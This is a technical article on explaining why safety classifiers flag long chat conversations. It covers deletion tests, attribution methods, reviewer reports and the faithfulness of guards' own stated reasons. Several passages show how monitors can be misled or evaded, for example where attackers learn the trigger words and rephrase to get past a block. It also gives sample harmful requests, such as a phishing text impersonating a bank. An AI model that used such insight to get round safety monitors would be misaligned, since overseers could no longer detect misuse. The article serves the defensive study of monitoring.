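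To label the evidence, the researchers replaced a turn or a span with neutral text, such as "Can you summarize the main points we have discussed so far?" They left the user's other messages unchanged and let the chat model answer again. A judge model scored how unsafe the behaviour was before and after the replacement. If the score fell by at least 0.40, the replaced text counted as strong evidence, and if it fell by between 0.25 and 0.40, the text counted as weak evidence. Text whose replacement changed the score by less than 0.15 could serve as a negative example.

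These labels identify the user's words that led a chat model to misbehave. A guard model reads a finished transcript, so something else may trigger its flag, possibly even text in one of the assistant's replies.

In 579 of the 1,217 adversarial conversations, no single-span replacement lowered the score enough to count. Spread-out or redundant evidence would produce this result, but some of these conversations may not have been unsafe. In the test set, two human annotators both judged the outcome at least partly unsafe in only 42% of these conversations, compared with 84% of the conversations with strong evidence.

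### Finding the turns and the words

MTAG-Probe encodes each turn separately, lets the turns influence one another, and then scores the whole conversation, each user turn and each user token. The researchers compared it with two LLMs, the chat model that had misbehaved and the judge model, which they simply asked to name the evidence. The first four rows of the table cover 250 conversations for which both LLMs gave usable answers, and the last row covers the 587 difficult harmless ones.

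| Measure (%) | MTAG-Probe | Chat model's own attribution | Safety judge's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn F1 | 63.6 | 35.6 | 39.5 |
| Span F1 | 91.5 | 75.6 | 71.5 |
| Top-ranked turn is labelled evidence | 85.0 | 59.0 | 83.0 |
| False attribution where no turn is labelled evidence | 28.7 | 99.3 | 94.7 |
| False attribution on difficult harmless conversations | 42.2 | 93.9 | 81.6 |

The safety judge ranked a correct turn first almost as often as MTAG-Probe did, but its turn F1 was much lower because it also marked many turns without labelled evidence. It marked at least one turn in nearly every conversation that had no labelled evidence. MTAG-Probe also marked many turns wrongly, as 44% of the turns it marked were not labelled evidence.

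The span F1 of 91.5% is less impressive than it looks. In a closely related group of test conversations, 82% of the characters that counted towards the span scores were evidence, so marking every character would have given an F1 of about 90%.

The study also tested gradient scores, though for a chat model's first unsafe reply rather than for a guard's verdict. Gradient times input ranked a correct turn first in 71.6% of conversations and IG did so in 49.5%, compared with 83.5% for MTAG-Probe. The gradients therefore gave some information about which turn mattered, but they gave almost none about which words did. On a measure of how well each method ranked characters, where 50% is chance, gradient times input scored 51.7% and IG 53.3%, while MTAG-Probe scored 94.4%.

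People largely agreed with MTAG-Probe's choices, which is evidence of plausibility. In 116 of the 117 test conversations that both annotators judged unsafe, the 15% of words it ranked highest included some from turns that each annotator considered essential. The result may not carry over to real users, because most of the benchmark is synthetic and turn F1 fell from 61.9% to 46.9% when the researchers paraphrased the user's messages. MTAG-Probe also never marks assistant replies, retrieved documents or tool output, although any of these can contribute to a flag.

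### Flags that survive the deletion

The experiment most relevant to explaining flags ran two open guard models, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, on 8,057 harmful conversations from Geometry, the dataset of Husieva and Alvarez. Llama Guard flagged 926 and ShieldGemma flagged 1,029, with only 255 in common. For each flagged conversation, the researchers deleted the user words that MTAG-Probe ranked highest and ran the guard again.

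| Deleted user words | Llama Guard flags prevented | ShieldGemma flags prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15% by MTAG-Probe | 50.6% | 28.7% |
| Random 15% | 17.7% | 15.2% |
| Top 15% by a list of alarming terms | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| Top 20% by MTAG-Probe | 60.8% | 34.7% |

MTAG-Probe clearly found words that affected both guards' flags. Yet deleting 15% of user words left about half of Llama Guard's flags and 71% of ShieldGemma's in place. This amounts to a remainder test of a generous display, because 15% of a conversation with 600 user words is 90 words. Deleting only ten words would presumably leave even more flags in place. Deleting alarming terms did worse than deleting words at random, so a display of those terms would have explained very little despite looking convincing.

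The flags may have survived because the evidence was spread out, but there are two other possible explanations. The ranking came from a trained localizer rather than from either guard's gradients. The localizer had learned what makes chat models misbehave, so it may have missed words that the guards relied on. The deletions also left the assistant's earlier replies in place, and a reply that restates or answers a harmful request could be enough for a flag even after the request is deleted. So the 71% figure doesn't measure how many of ShieldGemma's flags have spread-out evidence or how often a gradient display would lose the trigger.

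MTAG-Probe's own verdicts strengthen the case that the evidence is spread out, because the same model ranked the words and judged the conversation. It flagged 143 of the 182 unsafe test conversations. Deleting the 15% of words it ranked highest reversed 88 of those verdicts, and deleting the top 20% reversed only two more, so more than a third of its flags remained.

The results were different when the chat models regenerated every later reply. Deleting the top 15% of words then made 84.3% of the unsafe final replies safe. Deleting random words did so for 49.5% according to one judge and 43.1% according to another, so these chat models were easy to divert from unsafe replies. The experiment measures how the user's words affected the chat model, and it can't show how a guard would classify the original transcript.

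Flags on longer conversations were not consistently more likely to survive the deletion. It prevented 38% of Llama Guard's flags on conversations with up to five user turns and 51% on longer ones, although there were only 55 short conversations. For ShieldGemma, the figures were 32% and 26%. The number of deleted words grew with the conversation, so this comparison doesn't test a display with a fixed number of words.

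### Better detection with worse evidence

The study's ablations, in which the researchers removed parts of MTAG-Probe or changed its training, suggest that the model that detects unsafe conversations best does not also find the best evidence. Average precision measures how well each variant detects unsafe conversations, and the last column gives the share of unsafe test conversations in which deleting the top 15% of words reversed the verdict.

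| Variant | Average precision | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 94.5% | 48.4% |
| No fine-tuning of the language encoder | 96.1% | 45.1% |
| Detection and localization trained together from the start | 95.0% | 31.3% |
| No exchange of information between turns | 97.5% | 17.0% |
| Trained for detection only | 96.3% | 4.9% |

The variant without exchange between turns was the best detector, but its evidence had little effect. Apparently it could detect an unsafe conversation from separate signs in several turns without identifying which turns had steered the chat model. The detection-only variant is a weaker example because its word-scoring component was untrained.

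If each variant was used to score its own deletions, which seems likely, part of the gap may also reflect how easily its classification changes rather than how good its evidence is. Each variant was trained only once. Still, an operator who switches to a more accurate classifier has no reason to assume that its explanations are also better, and should repeat the deletion tests.

### Scoring turns before words

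In another control, the researchers kept MTAG-Probe's choice of turns and the number of words deleted from each, but deleted words at random places within those turns. This still reversed 44.0% of verdicts, compared with 48.4% for the original deletions, so most of the effect came from choosing the right turns. However, this control understates the importance of exact word choice. With about nine user turns per conversation, 15% of the words is more than one whole turn, so random deletions within two or three turns will often include the same words.

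A turn can also have properties that no single word has. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged an LLM's activations over each turn before extracting interpretable features. For a reply that gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle, these features included one for incorrect answers, whereas features computed token by token only picked up digits and arithmetic. Der and colleagues chose the example by hand, but it shows why pointing to the whole turn sometimes explains a flag better than any list of words.

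For a flag on a long conversation, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. Find the turn at which the classifier flagged the conversation. It may not be the latest one. According to a developer guide from Anthropic, a request can go straight to the fallback model because an earlier turn fell back, and the response then carries no marker of a switch.
2. Score whole turns. Replace each turn with neutral text, including the assistant's turns, and run the guard again each time. For an 18-turn conversation this takes 18 runs. On MTAG-Probe's own verdicts, ranking user turns by masking them one at a time reversed 36.8% at the 15% budget, with no trained localizer. Adding up gradient scores for each turn is a useful second ranking, because masking one turn at a time misses redundant turns.
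3. Test the leading turns jointly. Five turns have only 31 possible combinations, so the guard can run on the conversation without each of them.
4. Choose spans within the turns that mattered, with a separate budget for each turn. With five words per message, the earlier example could show "asked me never to contact" beside "find out which gym someone".
5. Delete all the kept spans together and run the guard on the remainder, then on the kept spans alone.

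Joint testing matters because methods that score texts one by one can fail here. *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that an existing method for tracing an LLM's output back to its context does less well when several texts cause the output together, or when several sets of texts would each be enough to cause it. Testing turns instead of words keeps the number of combinations manageable. If there are still too many to test, the search can follow *TracLLM* (2025), which scores groups of texts first and then searches only within the highest-scoring groups. As *ProxySPEX* suggests for words, the search can start with the highest-scoring turns, but a few low-scoring pairs are worth testing too, because redundant turns can each score low when tested alone.

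Deciding how many turns to show requires a separate cutoff. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) uses a relative cutoff when tracing the sources of a chat model's statements. The method gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence, then keeps up to three top turns that score at least 85% as high as the best one. It avoids an absolute threshold because the scores are small and vary across a conversation.

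Their work also shows that when an assistant's reply summarises something the user wrote earlier, a single round of attribution tends to stop at the summary and not reach the user's original words. On one set of customer-service conversations, a single round found only 18% of the original sources on average. Repeating the attribution on each intermediate reply raised this to 87%.

If a guard model responded to the assistant's summary, a faithful display has to show the summary, and stopping there may be correct. A reviewer may also want to know which message led to the summary. That requires tracing the chat model's reply, and the display should show the result separately from the explanation of the flag.

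Some operators may avoid the problem by splitting long inputs. Chen and colleagues ran guards on separate chunks of 64 to 512 words and flagged the whole text if any chunk was unsafe. Choosing the chunk size by input length, and leaving some inputs whole, raised the average F1 of six guards from 65% to 82% on their benchmark. A flag from one chunk is also much easier to explain, because the tool has to score only that chunk. But a guard that receives the gym question in one chunk and the message about the ex in another would flag neither.

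## Reporting the explanation to a reviewer

A report on a flag should put the test results beside the highlighted words, because the highlights look the same whether or not anyone has tested them. It should also describe the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

### A report on one flag

Suppose a user sends a 120-word message about a sister's birthday party. It contains the request "Write a text pretending to be her bank so she sends me her card number." A guard model with two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", flags the message. With invented numbers, the report could look like this:

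| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Unsafe, with a score of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.50 |
| Kept words | "pretending to be her bank so she sends me her card number" (12 of 120) |
| Remainder | 0.20, no flag |
| Kept words alone | 0.90, flag |
| Twelve random words deleted | No flag in 2 of 100 trials |
| Kept words replaced with neutral ones | 0.10, no flag |
| Classifier | Guard version 4, policy text of 1 November |
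| Attribution method | IG with 100 steps; the baseline blanks the user's text and leaves the policy text in place |
| Target | Logit of "unsafe" minus logit of "safe": 3.0 for the message, −2.0 for the baseline |
| Sum of all scores | 4.9, against a true difference of 5.0 |
| Cutting rule | The span with the highest total after subtracting 0.1 from each word's score |
| Kept share of the attribution mass | 4.6 of 5.8, or 79% |
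| All scores | Link to the full message with every word's score, including negative ones |
| Result | Short explanation found |

This explanation passes. Deleting the 12 words prevents the flag, deleting 12 random words almost never does, and the 12 words alone cause a flag. The neutral version, "Write a text inviting her to lunch", has no gaps, so the remainder's low score probably isn't due to garbled text. The scores sum to within 2% of the true difference, so 100 steps were enough. Words outside the highlight contribute the other 1.2 logits towards "unsafe", and a reviewer can find them in the full list.

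The first three of the 14 rows are enough to summarize each case in a queue, and the reviewer can click to see the rest. The classifier's version matters because retraining can change what triggers a flag even when the text stays the same.

If the classifier flags neither the highlighted words alone nor the rest of the text, the report should state that the highlighted words were necessary but other words also contributed. If it flags both, the tool should run again on the rest of the text and also show the other reason.

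The tool also needs to limit the length of each display, such as to 30 words in at most three places. It should report "no short explanation found" if the classifier still flags the remaining text at that limit, even after the tool has rescored that text. It should report the same if random deletions prevent the flag about as often as deleting the kept words does, or if the classifier still flags the text after several neutral rewordings. The reviewer should then see how many words the tool deleted, what the text scored without them, and which sentences or turns had the highest totals.

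The message should say "found" because the scores may have missed a short trigger. It will probably be common for long conversations, since many guard flags remained even after the words that MTAG-Probe ranked highest were deleted. A tool that tries thousands of word sets may also by chance find one that prevents the flag, so the report should give the number of sets tried.

### How people read highlights

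Even an accurate display can mislead, because readers don't judge a word's importance by its colour alone. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews, with each word shaded in some strength of red. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that judged the sentence's sentiment. Word length affected their ratings, even though the shades were random and gave no reason to rate long words differently from short ones.

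Colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest they rose because longer words had a larger coloured area behind them. Words with strongly positive or negative meanings got higher ratings too, apparently because people mixed in their own view of what should matter. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important.

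Two further studies tested whether these effects generalise. In one, 25 German speakers rated words for a fact-checking task, and capitalised words got higher ratings. In the other, 60 people saw IG scores from a real sentiment classifier. Only colour and word length affected ratings in all three studies.

In the message about the aunt's poison garden, "get" and "account" have the same score, but "account" would probably look more important. "Poison" might also seem more important because it is alarming, although Schuff and colleagues tested sentiment rather than danger. Their participants were untrained laypeople. Safety reviewers may do better, but ratings in the English study were still drifting upwards after 150 sentences, so practice alone may not stabilise how people read the colours.

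In their comments, participants seemed to treat very pale words and uncoloured words as different in kind, though the scores differed only slightly. One wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice" a surname with little or no colour. This is the most important finding for sparsified displays, because sparsification leaves discarded words without any colour, including words with substantial scores. In the poison-garden message, the half-of-maximum rule removes the colour from seven words that together hold 71% of the attribution mass, and a reader could easily conclude that they had no effect on the classifier. A thin underline for discarded words with positive scores would help, as would a printed note that 71% of the mass is not shown.

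Schuff and colleagues also tried bar charts in place of coloured backgrounds, and these removed the effect of word length. A small bar of fixed width above each word is an easy improvement to a reviewer's screen, though it can't correct for what readers already believe about a word.

### Turning scores into sentences

Many reviewers would rather read a sentence than a heat-map. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of turning attribution scores into sentences. The first searches for high-scoring words and spans and inserts them into handwritten templates. The second, from the paper's 2023 revision, gives GPT-3.5 the full text with a score in brackets after each word and asks for an explanation.

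They measured how much a sentence leaves out by its coverage, which is the sum of the absolute scores of the words it mentions, divided by the same sum for the whole text. This resembles the kept share but also counts negative scores. In the birthday example, the negative scores sum to −0.9, so if all 12 kept words scored positively, a sentence that mentioned them all would have a coverage of 4.6/6.7, or 69%.

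Ten people with a background in computational linguistics used explanations to guess what a BERT classifier had predicted about film reviews and news articles. Explanations written by GPT-3.5 led to the most accurate guesses on average and got the best ratings. But for a news article that BERT had labelled "Business", GPT-3.5 named "group" and "growth" as important when they were among the lowest-scoring words. "Growth" fits the label, so the mistake is hard to notice. Explanations built from templates can't contain this kind of error because they copy words directly from the scores, but participants found them less helpful.

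Guessing accuracy also measures how well an explanation conveys the verdict, which the reviewer already knows was "unsafe". The reviewer wants to know which words led to that verdict, and an explanation can make the verdict easy to guess while naming the wrong words.

Newer LLMs presumably copy scores much more accurately than GPT-3.5, but they could still misstate a request if the tool passed them only the kept words. A top-two cut leaves only "poison" and "get" from the poison-garden message. An LLM given those two words and the verdict might write, "The user asks how to get poison," when the real request was to get into the aunt's account. A reviewer who sees the two words highlighted can still read the message around them, but someone who reads only the LLM's sentence has no sign that anything is missing.

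Giving the LLM the whole text creates a different risk, that it will work out for itself why the message is harmful and present that as the classifier's reason, regardless of the scores. Its account of this message might be right, but only because the LLM understood the request.

A template that reports the deletion test avoids both problems: "The guard flagged this message. Without the words 'pretending to be her bank so she sends me her card number', it does not." The tool has measured both parts. If an operator wants an LLM to write more than this, the LLM should get the full text, all the scores and the test results, and the tool should check the words the LLM cites. Feldhus and colleagues checked whether each cited word was in the text and whether it was among the top-scoring words.

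### Evidence and reasons from the classifier itself

Some guard models write their own explanations, which can express how pieces of evidence combine better than highlights can. For example, a guard can write "The user is trying to locate an ex who asked for no contact", which a reviewer would otherwise have to infer from two highlighted phrases five turns apart. However, the explanation may not give the actual reason for the guard's verdict.

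Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested whether guards can identify the right evidence. They collected 1,993 English and Chinese prompts and ran them through four reasoning models, which gave 5,000 combinations of prompt, reasoning and response. Three other LLMs then labelled each part as safe or unsafe and quoted the words that supported the label. The researchers kept a quote only if it appeared exactly in the source text and came from an LLM whose label matched the majority. Human experts handled the cases where no quote met both conditions.

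Of the 18 guard models tested on the safety labels, only four explain their verdicts, so only those four have results for evidence. Token F1 measures the overlap between a guard's evidence and the annotators' quotes. It is twice the number of tokens they share, divided by their combined length. Scores ranged from 9.5% to 14.9%. The best of the four, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 11.7% on prompts, 14.9% on reasoning and 13.7% on responses, although its F1 for the safety labels was between 84% and 88%.

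Wu and colleagues conclude that guards struggle to extract evidence, but wordiness could account for much of the guards' low scores. If a guard's whole explanation counts as its evidence, a 60-word explanation containing all five words the annotators quoted scores 2 × 5/(60 + 5), or 15%, slightly more than the best result in the study. The average also includes safe texts, which make up 43% of the prompts, and it is often unclear which words make a text safe. More fundamentally, overlap with quotes chosen by other LLMs measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

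Anthropic now collects stated reasons on a large scale. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the conversation's safety. Claude reports the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and, in one sentence, what led to the assessment. With Claude Fable 5, the system flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

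Those figures describe the flags, and a good flag can come with a poor explanation. The training apparently did little to prevent this. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that in the final stage Anthropic rewarded the correct format, flag, category, subcategory and refusal label, and a priority close to a stronger model's, but it doesn't list the explanatory sentence. Claude may have learned to write good explanations in an earlier stage by imitating the stronger model's examples, but imitation teaches a model what such sentences look like rather than how to report what affected its own flag.

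Reasoning that a guard writes before its verdict could influence the result, but it did not improve average F1 in Na's (2026) *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* Na trained the same small LLM, Llama-3.2-1B, in two ways on the same data. The version that wrote out its reasoning first reached an average F1 of 81.35, while the version that gave only the verdict reached 81.42. LeanGuard, a verdict-only encoder a third of the size, scored 82.90.

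Na also had a reasoning guard write its reasoning several times for each input and took the majority verdict, which differed from the original for about 5% of inputs. Early in the reasoning, a probe on the guard's activations gave about the same confidence that an input was harmful as it did at the verdict (0.67 at both points). Na concludes that the reasoning often justifies a decision the guard has already made.

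The stable verdicts are weaker evidence for this than the probe. If every sample of reasoning mentions the same bomb recipe, the verdicts will agree even if they depend on the reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with an argument for the opposite verdict would be a more direct test. The guards were also small, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and Na acknowledges that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. But the results give an operator no reason to treat a guard's reasoning as an account of how it decided.

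Na still sees value in a written rationale that people can audit. They can check whether its argument is sound and fits the policy, but to learn whether the guard relied on it, they have to change the text.

Quoted evidence can go through the same deletion tests as kept tokens. The quotes must have a length limit, because a guard that quoted the entire message would always pass. A guard that reasons must redo its reasoning after each deletion.

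A free-text reason from the guard doesn't identify specific words to delete, so the tester has to edit the message until the reason no longer applies. Suppose the guard's reason for the birthday flag is that the user is hostile towards the sister, and the message does contain a rude remark about her. If the guard still flags the message after the tester makes that remark friendly, hostility was not the trigger. Prompting the guard to quote the exact words behind each reason makes the test easier and less dependent on the tester's judgment.

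### What each use can tolerate

In triage, a reviewer decides which flags to look at first. A fast method such as a single gradient pass or a self-assessment is adequate, because someone will read the important cases in full. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Anthropic uses self-assessments this way, for monitoring and offline review, and doesn't show them to users. An occasional poor explanation wastes a few minutes, but a display that makes a serious case look harmless is dangerous, as when it highlights the gym question and not the message about the ex. Reviewers therefore shouldn't close a case on the highlights alone, and reading a random sample of low-priority flags in full would show how often the explanations mislead them.

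An engineer repairing false positives looks for patterns across many flags, so random errors matter less. If a tool loses the trigger in a random 20% of 1,000 false positives, the other 800 displays will still reveal a common cause. Systematic errors are much worse, because a rule that always drops long phrases would leave the engineer with a list of single keywords, and the retrained classifier might still flag texts for those phrases. Span-based rules suit this work, as do negative scores, which show the wording that already makes the classifier less likely to flag a text. The engineer can confirm a suspected cause by rewording it in a few hundred flagged texts and counting how many flags disappear.

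Appeals need the most care because each decision concerns one person, and the consequences can go beyond a blocked message. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that classifiers help the company decide when to take enforcement action. An explanation method that is right for 95% of flags may be wrong for the one under appeal, so that explanation needs its own deletion tests, and the reviewer should read the whole text. If the tool finds no short explanation, the reviewer should judge the text against the policy without one. Even a faithful explanation doesn't settle the appeal, because a classifier can rely on exactly the highlighted words and still be wrong to flag the text.

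Deciding how much of this to show the user is harder. Someone whose harmless message was blocked can argue their case better if they see the exact words, but an attacker can use the same words to work out what to rephrase. In child-safety refusals, Anthropic instructs Claude to state the principle but not the cues it noticed, because describing the boundary shows people how to get around it. According to the article from 凤凰网, if self-assessment blocked requests in real time, attackers could see what triggered a block and try again, and their success rate would fall only from 79% to 54%.

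A reasonable compromise is to give the reviewer the full report and the user only the policy category, then show the user the words if the reviewer finds the flag was mistaken. For low-risk categories, the operator could show the words from the start. Users wrongly flagged under a high-risk category would still have to appeal without knowing what triggered the flag, which makes it more important that the reviewer's copy is accurate.
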